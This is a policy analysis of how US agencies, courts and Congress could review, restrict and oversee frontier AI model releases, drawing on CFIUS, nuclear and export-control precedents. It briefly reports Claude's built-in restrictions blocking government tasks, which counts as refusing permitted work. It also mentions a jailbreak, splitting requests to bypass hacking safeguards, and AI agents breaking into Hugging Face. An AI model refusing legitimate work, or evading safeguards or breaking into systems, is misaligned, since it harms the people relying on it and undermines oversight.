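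The lead agency could reject weak objections, but it might also reject good ones that it did not understand. For example, a Commerce official who knew little about warheads might dismiss the Energy Department's warning about a model. Congress could require the lead agency to explain in writing why it was overruling a specialist, and give the specialist a few days to appeal before the model's release.

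In *Congress's Agency Coordination*, Shah (2019) warns that laws requiring agencies to coordinate can blur accountability and weaken the president's control. Shah prefers to involve the president before the agencies start working together. For AI, the president could approve the standard for dangerous models before anyone knows which company's model will fail it.

A deadline can prevent a wait like China Mobile's, but only if it is hard to avoid. CFIUS's review of the U.S. Steel deal took almost nine months because the companies withdrew and refiled their notice twice, which restarted the deadline each time. An AI law could allow only one restart. Some developers would then lose the chance to fix a problem through further talks, but an agency could not delay a model indefinitely by hinting that it would refuse approval unless the developer refiled.

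### What should happen when time runs out?

A deadline needs a default rule for what happens if officials miss it. Suppose all five agencies had to agree either to approve a model or to forbid it. With the same independent error rates, they would disagree on 94% of dangerous models, and the default would decide those cases.

The right default depends on whether the developer can undo the release. Suppose officials think there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous when the deadline arrives. Let D be the harm from holding back a safe model and L the total harm that a dangerous one could do. If nobody could stop the harm after a release, waiting would be better if 0.05 × L exceeded 0.95 × D, which means L would be more than 19 times D.

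Published weights are close to this case because nobody can recall them. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers may be able to cut off access after only a twentieth of the harm has happened. Waiting would then be justified only if L were more than 380 times D.

These defaults would reflect the difference:

| Planned release | Can the developer undo it? | If officials miss the deadline |
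|---|---|---|
| On the developer's servers, for vetted customers | Mostly, by cutting off access | The release goes ahead |
| On the developer's servers, for the public | Partly, because some harm may already have happened | The release goes ahead with the safeguards officials have tested |
| Published weights | No | The developer waits, and a more senior official must decide |

The middle case is the hardest because a company that switches off its chatbot still cannot take back instructions for making a virus from someone who has already read them. If early tests find that kind of danger, the law should make the developer wait, even if the model would stay on the company's servers.

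Agencies or developers could exploit the default that applies when a review deadline passes. If a missed deadline blocks the release, an agency can veto a model by doing nothing, so the case should move automatically to someone who must give an answer. If a missed deadline permits the release, a developer can gain by withholding test results until time runs out, so the deadline clock should stop while officials wait for required evidence. The lead agency, rather than the agency that may object, should decide when the evidence is complete.

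The export rules treat a department's silence as consent. The same rule would be reasonable for an AI model that its developer can withdraw, but dangerous for published weights.

### Written dissents and escalation

Trump's 2025 review required each CFIUS member to give its position and reasons in writing. An official who has to defend an objection on paper may think harder before making it. Suppose the written requirement cut each agency's false objections in the five-agency example from 10% to 5%, but also made officials slightly too cautious, so that each agency caught 45% of dangerous models instead of 50%. If any one agency could veto a model, the five together would then stop 23% of safe models instead of 41%, and would still catch 95% of dangerous ones.

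Written positions do less for public accountability if only the president reads them. Agencies could publish their votes with a short reason and put classified details in an unpublished annex. A developer would then know which agency had objected and what kind of problem to fix. But officials who might have been more candid in private might vote for the popular answer if their votes are public, especially shortly before an election.

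Escalation ensures that someone eventually decides. It works best when reserved for a few hard cases, because senior officials have little time and may know less about the technology than the people they overrule. It also makes a technical dispute more political. Biden had promised the steelworkers' union that U.S. Steel would stay American, and the Trump administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic when it had to judge how dangerous Fable 5 was.

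AI disputes could go first to a small group of deputy secretaries, who would have a few days to settle them. If a dispute still reached the president, the law could require a public explanation whenever the president overruled most of the agencies. The public would then know whether most agencies had recommended the president's decision, although the president could still take politics into account.

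### Why overlap can still be useful

Congress could avoid many of these problems by giving the whole decision to one agency. But the average American law gives authority to almost three executive agencies, according to research by Farhang and Yaver cited in *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*. Biber (2012) expects people will always argue about whether to combine decisions or split them up.

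Freeman and Rossi argue in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* that merging agencies will not solve the problems of shared authority. A merger can move a disagreement inside one organization, where outsiders are less likely to see it. It took months of public hearings to expose how much the Atomic Energy Commission's own experts disagreed about emergency cooling.

*Improving Coordination of Related Agency Responsibilities* (2012), Freeman and Rossi's report to the Administrative Conference, does not oppose all fragmentation. Overlap is most useful when agencies bring different evidence, such as hacking tests from the NSA and biology tests from CAISI. A second agency that only reread the NSA's report would add delay but little protection.

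Overlap can also make it harder to punish a company for political reasons. Lutnick's June 2026 letter to Anthropic did not go through interagency review. If the law had required a second department's signature, the letter might have gone out anyway, but another secretary would have had to examine the evidence and share responsibility for the result. But the president can dismiss both secretaries, so a second signature offers limited protection when the pressure comes from the White House.

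## What courts can review

The president can dismiss a cabinet secretary but not a federal judge, so a court is the obvious place for a company to take a complaint about political pressure. Three questions determine how much a court can do for it:

- May a court hear the case? Congress can exempt a decision from review or send every challenge to one court.
- What evidence may the challenger see? The government can often withhold classified material from a company even when the judge reads it.
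- How far does the judge defer? A judge may decide a point independently, ask only whether officials had sensible reasons, or accept a security prediction almost without question.

A security agency's involvement can change just one of these answers. For example, a company may win the right to see evidence behind a decision that no court can overturn.

### Ralls and the Oregon wind farms

In March 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon. The sites were in or near restricted airspace that the Navy used for training. Ralls told CFIUS about the purchase only after completing it. CFIUS ordered the company to stop building, and in September President Obama ordered it to sell the projects, both without showing Ralls the evidence against it.

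The investment law bars courts from reviewing the president's findings or the decision to block a deal. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Ralls could still challenge the procedure. Ralls already owned the projects, and the Constitution forbids the government to take property without due process. Officials therefore had to tell Ralls what they planned to do, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply, but they could keep the classified evidence secret.

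The judges could decide whether Ralls had a fair chance to answer, but not whether its turbines endangered the Navy. A president could read the company's reply and still reach the same conclusion, and no court could say it was wrong. Ralls settled with the government in 2015 and agreed to sell the projects.

The right to reply can still expose a factual mistake, and it now protects more than property. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled for Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Defense Department had listed as a "Chinese military company". The court held that officials who label a company a security risk must first disclose their unclassified evidence and accept a written reply, unless they show a specific need for urgency. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which applied the Hesai ruling to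 Anthropic, explains that to get these protections, a company must have lost a legal right as well as its good name. The NSA's "covered frontier model" label might not meet that test, because it doesn't prohibit anything by itself.

### China Telecom and TikTok

Congress lets companies appeal when the FCC revokes their licenses, so China Telecom could challenge the decision itself. The company argued in the D.C. Circuit that the FCC should have given it a live hearing. In December 2022 the judges held that written arguments were enough, and that the FCC had reasoned sensibly from substantial evidence. The FCC did not have to prove that China Telecom had already spied for Beijing, because the case was about what the Chinese government could make the company do.

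In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The justices gave "substantial respect" to the government's judgment that China could use the app to collect data on 170 million Americans. The government had also filed classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not read, but the Court said it relied only on the public record. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed this in a separate opinion, warning that secret evidence in court raises serious constitutional concerns.

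In both cases the government could win with public evidence, so neither shows what judges would do if the public evidence were weak and the secret evidence strong. That could easily happen with an AI model.

### Security clearances and export controls

Judges defer most to the government's decisions about whom to trust with secrets. *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) concerned a worker at a submarine base who lost his job after the Navy denied him a clearance, citing his criminal convictions and past drinking. The Supreme Court held that a civil-service board could not review the merits of the denial, because nobody has a right to a clearance and the Navy was better placed to predict who might endanger its secrets. The board could still check whether the Navy had followed its procedures.

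If a security agency denied a clearance to one of a civilian AI regulator's engineers, a court would rarely ask whether the reason was good. This gives security agencies power over the regulator. Congress could change the rule, which the Supreme Court said applies "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise".

Congress also restricted court challenges to export controls. Companies usually sue agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge overturn an arbitrary or unlawful decision. The 2018 export statute exempts export-control decisions from that act's rules on public comment, hearings and judicial review. Anthropic therefore could not have asked a judge to set aside Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June 2026 letter on the sole ground that it was arbitrary.

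According to Lawfare, the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that courts can still hear constitutional claims despite broad limits on review, unless Congress clearly intends to block those claims. A company could argue, for example, that officials had punished it for its opinions.

A company can also claim that officials acted entirely outside their legal powers, but this is hard to prove. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit rejected such a claim from Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company on the Entity List, because the company could not show that Commerce had violated a clear and mandatory limit. In a 2025 case about the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Supreme Court compared such claims to "a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. Anthropic could have argued that letting a foreigner use Fable 5 is not an export. But even a judge who thought Commerce's reading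 was mistaken would have had to let it stand unless it was plainly forbidden.

### Anthropic's two cases against the Pentagon

Anthropic did sue over a different decision. In late 2025 the Defense Department asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude, but Anthropic kept its bans on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

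The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* explains that the company challenged each designation in a different court. It filed both cases on March 9, and they had opposite outcomes.

| | Defense procurement law (section 3252) | 2018 supply-chain law (section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
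| Court | Federal trial court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Emergency ruling | Designation blocked, March 26 | Designation left in force, April 8 |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful by 2–1, September 25 |
| Why officials acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Chance to reply | None before the decision | Fair |

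The ruling by the California judge, Rita Lin, also covered the February orders, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The government based its whole case on a four-page memo warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the department had installed it, and the government stopped relying on that warning.

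The department's own rules required a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but the memo came from Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The day after the department finalized the designation, Michael told the company they were "very close" to a deal. Lin accepted that judges owe deference on national security, but found no basis for thinking Anthropic would sabotage its model.

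Lin did not have to evaluate any intelligence to see that the wrong official had written the assessment. If a hybrid design required the Energy Department to assess nuclear risks or the NSA to assess hacking risks, a judge with no expertise in either subject could likewise check whether the required agency had made the assessment.

The D.C. Circuit was more willing to accept the department's fears. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Claude's built-in restrictions had blocked government tasks more than once, and that a dispute about a military operation abroad had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Lin had considered a similar refusal at the CDC, and noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

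The laws' wording explains part of the difference, since a company can be "any person" without being an adversary. The procedures also differed. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it received notice on March 4 but did not get the written determination until March 19. Miller (2026) reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* that the department later considered the company's objections and reaffirmed the designation in June. The government argued that the two designations were separate actions with different scopes, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

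The judges differed in how much they deferred to the government. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war. At the May hearing, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the September ruling.

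In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies on what unclear laws mean, so judges now interpret most statutes themselves. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the D.C. Circuit misread a statute by relying on a dictionary instead of Congress's account of the threats it had in mind.

In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would agree. Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling. If both rulings stand, the Defense Department can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but officials cannot enforce the wider bans.

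Both cases concern the government as a customer, a role in which it has more freedom than it does as a regulator. Lin relied on this distinction when she found that Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic, even on private work, went far beyond ending a contract. An order against releasing a model would also restrict what a company sells to others, so the D.C. Circuit might review it more strictly than it reviewed a choice of supplier.

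### Why Anthropic might not sue over the June letter

A customer with employees in Canada challenged the June export restrictions, but Anthropic negotiated and is not known to have sued. It had several reasons to avoid court, including the time a ruling could take. Judge Lin took 17 days to temporarily block the Pentagon's designation, in a case where the ordinary grounds for review were available, and the entire export dispute lasted 18 days.

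Anthropic could have claimed that Lutnick was retaliating for its quarrel with the Pentagon. But Lutnick could point to a jailbreak that the NSA had examined, whereas the Pentagon had little evidence of sabotage. A lawsuit might also have drawn attention to the jailbreak and angered the officials who could restore the model.

Large developers may also prefer to keep their influence. Heath argues that companies confident of access to the White House can gain more by shaping officials' choices than by seeking comprehensive regulation. This argument fits the companies that helped with the framework for Executive Order 14409 better than Anthropic, which had poor relations with the administration in June.

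Another obstacle to the customer's suit is that the government can argue the dispute ended when Lutnick lifted the controls. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), however, the Supreme Court let a man continue his case after the FBI took him off the No Fly List, because the government had not shown that he would stay off it. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls on Anthropic, which would help the customer argue that this case should continue too.

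Officials cannot avoid review just by acting informally. Lin treated Hegseth's social media post as a reviewable decision because it gave contractors a definite command.

### Commissions after Trump v. Slaughter

Companies now have less reason to expect a commission to resist the White House. *Trump v. Slaughter* overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had let Congress protect Federal Trade Commission members from dismissal except for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

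The new ruling covers the heads of all agencies that exercise executive power, according to Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency*. Chief Justice John Roberts acknowledged that some offices do not have executive power, but his examples were federal courts and the Federal Reserve, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). An agency that licenses reactors, telephone companies or AI models would be hard to fit into that exception.

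The law that created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has the same wording about neglect and malfeasance, which is now probably unenforceable. The FCC's law never included that wording, so the ruling changed less there. It removed the basis for the long-held assumption that the president could not dismiss FCC commissioners at will.

Both commissions must still give reasons that can survive an appeal. A president can replace commissioners who refuse to revoke a license, but the new commissioners will also need evidence that satisfies a court.

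### Licenses to publish model weights

A developer that wants to publish a model's weights may also have a constitutional argument. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a challenge to export rules on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. Weights are a harder case because nobody writes the numbers directly or reads them to learn someone's ideas.

If judges treated model weights as speech, requiring a license to publish them could look like censorship. The Supreme Court set limits on film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). A censor had to decide quickly and, to stop a film, had to go to court and prove that the film was not protected. The court then had to rule promptly.

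An AI licensing law could prepare for a legal challenge by setting a clear standard and a short deadline for decisions on open-weight models, and by sending any refusal straight to a judge. A rule that made the developer wait whenever officials missed their deadline would be especially vulnerable. Even a careful law might fail. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings leave the government little room to regulate these models. The legal problem is smaller when the model stays on the developer's servers, because the license can focus on the security of a service.

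### How could a court test secret evidence?

Suppose a regulator withdraws a model's license because the NSA has secretly read a hacking group's messages about bypassing its safeguards.

The simplest remedy is an unclassified summary. Criminal courts use these under a 1980 law, which requires a summary to give the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense" as the classified material would. In a 2012 case about an Oregon charity, a federal appeals court held that the Treasury should have considered using a summary or a lawyer with a security clearance, but found that the mistake had not affected the result.

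A good summary might describe how users can get past the company's hacking safeguards by splitting a request into harmless-looking parts, which the company could quickly test. The company would have no specific claim to respond to if the summary mentioned only "credible intelligence of misuse."

When a useful summary would reveal too much, a cleared lawyer could read the file and argue for the company. But the lawyer might not know whether the attack would work, and could not discuss the file with the company's uncleared engineers. Cleared engineers would help more. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Anthropic had obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. A new competitor might have no cleared staff, and under *Egan* it could do little if the government refused to clear its employees.

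A judge could also read the messages privately. This protects the source but leaves the judge with only the government's explanation of them. The court could appoint its own expert with a security clearance to look for mistakes, such as messages that describe an older version of the model.

Congress could go further and create a specialized court with secure rooms and permanent technical staff. The nearest model is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, where federal judges consider secret requests for wiretaps. Its judges usually hear only from the government, though since 2015 they have been able to consult a panel of outside advisers. The judges approved every application to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, but in 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in those applications.

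A specialized AI court might also hear too few cases to develop much expertise. An ordinary federal court could handle these cases if Congress gave it a cleared technical expert and required an unclassified summary in every case. The judge could compare the summary with the original and send the summary back if it left out something the company needed to answer. But the FRONTIER Act would mostly deny the company access to a court until the commerce secretary issued a final order.

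## What Congress can see and correct

Congress can respond to a bad decision about an AI model without waiting for a lawsuit, whereas a court can act only after someone sues, and most people harmed by the decision would have no case to bring. Legislative accountability means that Congress can learn what officials decided, question them about it, and change the result.

Members of Congress can know about a program without being able to check what officials tell them about it. In 2003 the White House told a few members about the NSA's warrantless wiretapping but did not let them consult their staff. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities".

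In the Dubai ports case of 2006, Congress learned about a decision late but still changed its result. The House Appropriations Committee voted 62–2 to block the deal through a spending bill, and the company announced the next day that it would give up the American terminals.

### Briefings, audits and budgets

The president must keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, usually through classified briefings. Members of Congress can receive classified information because of their office, but their staff need clearances. It is unclear whether the president's duty to inform the committees covers the NSA's AI reviews, since testing an American company's product may not count as an intelligence activity.

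Congress can avoid such doubts by specifying what a report must contain and when it is due. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would require that four committees receive a copy of any emergency order within three days.

Inspectors general work inside agencies, can read most classified files, and report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. The defense and treasury secretaries can halt some of their investigations on national-security grounds but must tell Congress why. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without the 30 days' notice to Congress that the law requires. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

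The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress, so the president cannot dismiss its auditors. But it usually needs a committee to request an audit. In 2008 the head of the GAO told senators that its auditors had office space at the NSA but weren't using it, because Congress had sent them no requests.

Senators can also demand answers and promises from nominees before confirming them, but only for jobs that need confirmation. Trump's Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026), so senators get no separate vote on who runs it.

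Congress's strongest tool is its control over budgets, but it is hard to use precisely. Congress could forbid the NSA to spend money on AI reviews until officials publish the criteria. That might stop useful tests, and it would do little about informal pressure, because calling a company to ask it to delay a model takes almost no money.

### What CFIUS tells Congress

CFIUS reports to Congress in three ways. After it clears a deal, the Treasury and the co-lead agency send a certification to party leaders and the committees that oversee the two agencies. Once a case is over, those leaders and the senior members of the committees can request a briefing, classified if necessary, and send staff with security clearances. CFIUS also writes an annual report with a public version, which gives mostly totals, and a classified version, which names the companies, including those that withdrew.

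Congress can therefore learn a good deal and ask questions, such as whether a company has kept its promises. But CFIUS doesn't have to brief anyone while a case is open, and Congress can reverse the outcome only by passing a law. Members have had more effect on the rules for future cases, as they did after the ports deal.

An AI review could adopt the two-version report format but would need to publish more often, because a developer may have replaced a model by the time a yearly report on it appears.

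### Which committee is responsible?

Each congressional committee oversees particular agencies, so a hybrid design usually has several overseers. The table shows the main ones for the 2026 arrangements.

| Activity | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA's hacking tests | Intelligence, Armed Services | Intelligence, Armed Services |
| Commerce's export controls | Banking | Foreign Affairs |
| CAISI's model tests | Commerce | Science |
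| CISA's defense of civilian networks | Homeland Security | Homeland Security |
| The NNSA's nuclear expertise | Armed Services | Armed Services |

An official can answer a question truthfully by pointing to an agency that the committee doesn't oversee. In July, for example, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export bureau, told a House committee that analyzing Anthropic's models was CAISI's job. To learn more, Congress would have needed witnesses from CAISI and the NSA, who usually answer to other committees.

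Some senators have tried to work across these boundaries. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, and Mike Rounds, a Republican who chairs the Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity panel, wrote jointly to the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the White House science office. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, they asked for enough money and expertise for CAISI and for independent testing at the Energy Department's laboratories. Rounds also sits on the Intelligence Committee, the main Senate overseer of Clayton's office.

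### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress once solved this problem for nuclear technology by creating a single committee. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives. The Act required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of all the AEC's activities, secret or not. In 1954 Congress placed a similar duty on the Defense Department for its nuclear work.

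The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had more power than most oversight committees. It handled nearly all atomic energy bills for both chambers and could send them to the floor, whereas other joint committees could only study a subject. Its members often served for many years, and its cleared staff came to know the weapons and reactor programs well.

Congress sometimes used what it knew to correct the AEC. In 1956 the AEC approved the fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie without publishing its outside experts' doubts. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the joint committee, objected. The next year Congress required those experts to report publicly on every proposed power reactor and required the AEC to hold a public hearing on each.

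But the committee usually wanted more nuclear technology. In 1949 most of the AEC's commissioners, and all the scientific advisers who considered the question, opposed a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb. Senator Brien McMahon, the committee's chairman, pressed President Truman to go ahead, and Truman did so in January 1950. The committee later championed nuclear submarines and power stations. Members who doubted the program had little chance to challenge it, because few of them could see the evidence and almost every bill came from the program's supporters.

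The committee also created a security risk. Its staff had written a secret history of the hydrogen bomb, and in January 1953 the physicist John Wheeler lost part of it on an overnight train to Washington. The government never found the missing part.

By the mid-1970s Congress had broken up the AEC, which had been the committee's main reason to exist. Several of the committee's most powerful members had retired, and critics saw it as an ally of the nuclear industry. Other committees also wanted a share of energy policy after the oil crisis. Congress took away the committee's power over bills and abolished it in 1977. Responsibility for nuclear weapons went to the armed services committees, and responsibility for civilian nuclear power went to several others.

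### One cleared committee for AI?

The main argument for a similar AI committee is that it could see all the agencies' work on AI. Its staff could compare the NSA's tests of a model with CAISI's, then ask why Commerce had restricted one company's model and not another's. Officials could not send its members to a different committee for the answer. It could also afford to hire engineers who understood the tests, while few committees could afford to hire them for only one part of their work.

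The 9/11 Commission made a similar case in 2004. It called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional" and suggested either a joint committee modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy or a single powerful committee in each chamber. Congress did not create the joint committee. The commission also found that leaders of the new Department of Homeland Security had to appear before 88 committees and subcommittees.

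The atomic committee's history is also the main argument against creating a similar committee for AI. Lawmakers who join a committee on a technology often admire the technology or represent places that profit from it. If they become too close to the NSA or the AI companies, other members of Congress may not know enough to notice. AI also affects schools, courts and jobs, and those effects need to be debated by people who have not seen classified files.

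Congress could keep much of the benefit by giving a joint committee full access to information but leaving bills to the existing committees. Each of those committees could supply a few members, as four other committees do for the Senate Intelligence Committee, and the members could serve limited terms. The joint committee would be good at learning and questioning, but the other committees would still have to act to change the law. This would be slower, but a mistaken or captured joint committee could not control the law by itself.

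### The letters of 2026

Most known requests for information about the AI framework have come in letters. On August 3, 2026, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democrats wrote to six officials at the White House and the State, Treasury and Commerce departments. Gillibrand sits on the Intelligence and Armed Services committees, according to her office's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Another signer, Mark Warner, is vice chair of the Intelligence Committee.

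The letter, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), contains nine questions. The senators asked which agencies and officials judge a model's risk, what legal powers they use and how a company can appeal. They also asked how officials record changes they informally pressure a company to make. Without a record, a later Congress may never discover that pressure.

The senators argued that secrecy could help China, because customers who fear another sudden shutdown may choose Chinese models. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

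Three AI companies had commented on the draft framework. By October, two Democratic senators were asking about the industry's influence on it, according to Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026).

The public record does not show whether the administration answered the August letter or gave any committee a classified briefing on the framework. The intelligence committees may know more than they can disclose. VandeHei reported in December that the NSA was examining unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and the public record also does not show whether Congress knew about this.

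The letters are easy to ignore because the minority party cannot normally issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. In 2017 the Justice Department advised that individual members, including a committee's senior minority member, have no power of their own to conduct oversight. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, had to ask its Republican chairman for a hearing with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to the committee. She asked on June 8, four days before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic.

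On September 30, a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to testify, according to Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). In November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, formed a caucus on AI safety that plans to arrange briefings, according to Smalley's *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (2026). A caucus is a voluntary group and cannot compel anyone to attend its briefings.

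### Why the administration kept the framework secret

The administration gave its fullest explanation to the nonprofit Protect Democracy, which had sued for the documents. On October 30 the administration withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes them as a seven-page framework, a seven-page draft of the executive order, and 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model early. The first message dates from June 25, five weeks before officials finished the framework.

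The administration gave four reasons for withholding them:

- Disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".
- A 2015 law protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government.
- The names of trusted partners came from companies' confidential customer lists.
- Officials and lawyers must be able to advise the president candidly.

These reasons justify some secrecy. A list of partners could help hackers choose targets, and a draft order may contain private legal advice. But officials could withhold the partners' names and still publish the criteria for choosing them. The need for candor is also a weaker reason to hide a finished policy than a draft. The national-security exemption covers only classified information, and it seems unlikely that every sentence of a framework that officials showed to Meta and Nvidia would qualify.

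The encryption scare is a better example of useful secrecy. VandeHei reports that the companies and the administration discussed the problem privately for months before the NSA warned the public. An earlier announcement might have encouraged China to steal the research before instructions for defenders were ready. That risk was a reason to delay the public warning, but not to keep the matter from cleared members of Congress.

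The Freedom of Information Act, under which Protect Democracy sued, does not allow agencies to withhold information from Congress. A committee chair could therefore demand the same 60 pages, though the president might claim executive privilege, a constitutional right to keep some advice confidential.

### Public reports with classified annexes

Congress could require the administration to publish the framework and report regularly on its use. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), De Mooy proposes annual figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended. Officials would also have to promptly announce any restriction that resulted from a review and state the basis for it.

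Suppose the NSA delays a model because it can break into the control systems of water plants. Officials could divide the information like this:

| Subject | Public report | Classified annex for Congress | Kept by the agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger | Serious hacking risk | Test scores and the type of target | Prompts and working attack code |
| The decision | A 21-day delay, then release with new safeguards | Each agency's advice and any dissent | Intelligence sources |
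| Early access | Number of partners and the criteria | Partners' names | Flaws in each partner's systems |

Because there are only a few leading developers, even the public column might identify the company. Officials could delay a public entry until the model came out or the developer fixed the flaw, as long as Congress received the annex on time.

A reporting duty also needs a consequence for breaking it. De Mooy suggests that a missed report should trigger a notice to an inspector general or Congress. A subpoena alone may be too slow. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 and did not question him until June 2021.

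### Expiry dates

De Mooy also proposes that the review's authority expire, or need renewal by Congress, if officials repeatedly fail to report. An expiry date gives Congress leverage because officials who want to keep a power must explain to Congress how they used it. When part of the Patriot Act expired in June 2015, Congress replaced it with a law that ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records.

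The same law shows why an expiry date is not enough. Congress had renewed it in 2011, when many House members did not know about the phone-records program. The administration had prepared a classified description for them, but the House Intelligence Committee did not pass it on. A renewal vote on AI reviews would need a public summary and a classified account that every member could read.

Expiry could also end useful safety testing if officials missed a deadline. Congress could reduce that risk by letting the power to restrict models expire while the tests continued. The current review is harder to control this way because it rests on an executive order rather than a statute that can lapse.

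### Could Congress override a decision?

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to hold hearings and consider giving itself the power to override any restriction on a model, whichever law officials used to impose it. Since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, Congress has been able to override such decisions only by passing a new law, which the president can veto. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the national emergency Trump had declared at the Mexican border. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248–181 to override him, well short of the two-thirds needed.

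Congress could instead write a law under which a restriction would end after 60 days unless both chambers voted to continue it. The president could no longer keep a restriction in place by vetoing a resolution to end it, because the restriction would expire if Congress did nothing. Members could debate the length of the restriction, the general danger and any disagreement among the agencies in public, and read the test results in a secure room.

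However, a dangerous model could then go back on sale if Congress failed to act during a recess or an unrelated dispute. The risk is greatest for open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released. For those, Congress could keep the restriction in place until it votes and require both chambers to vote by a fixed date.
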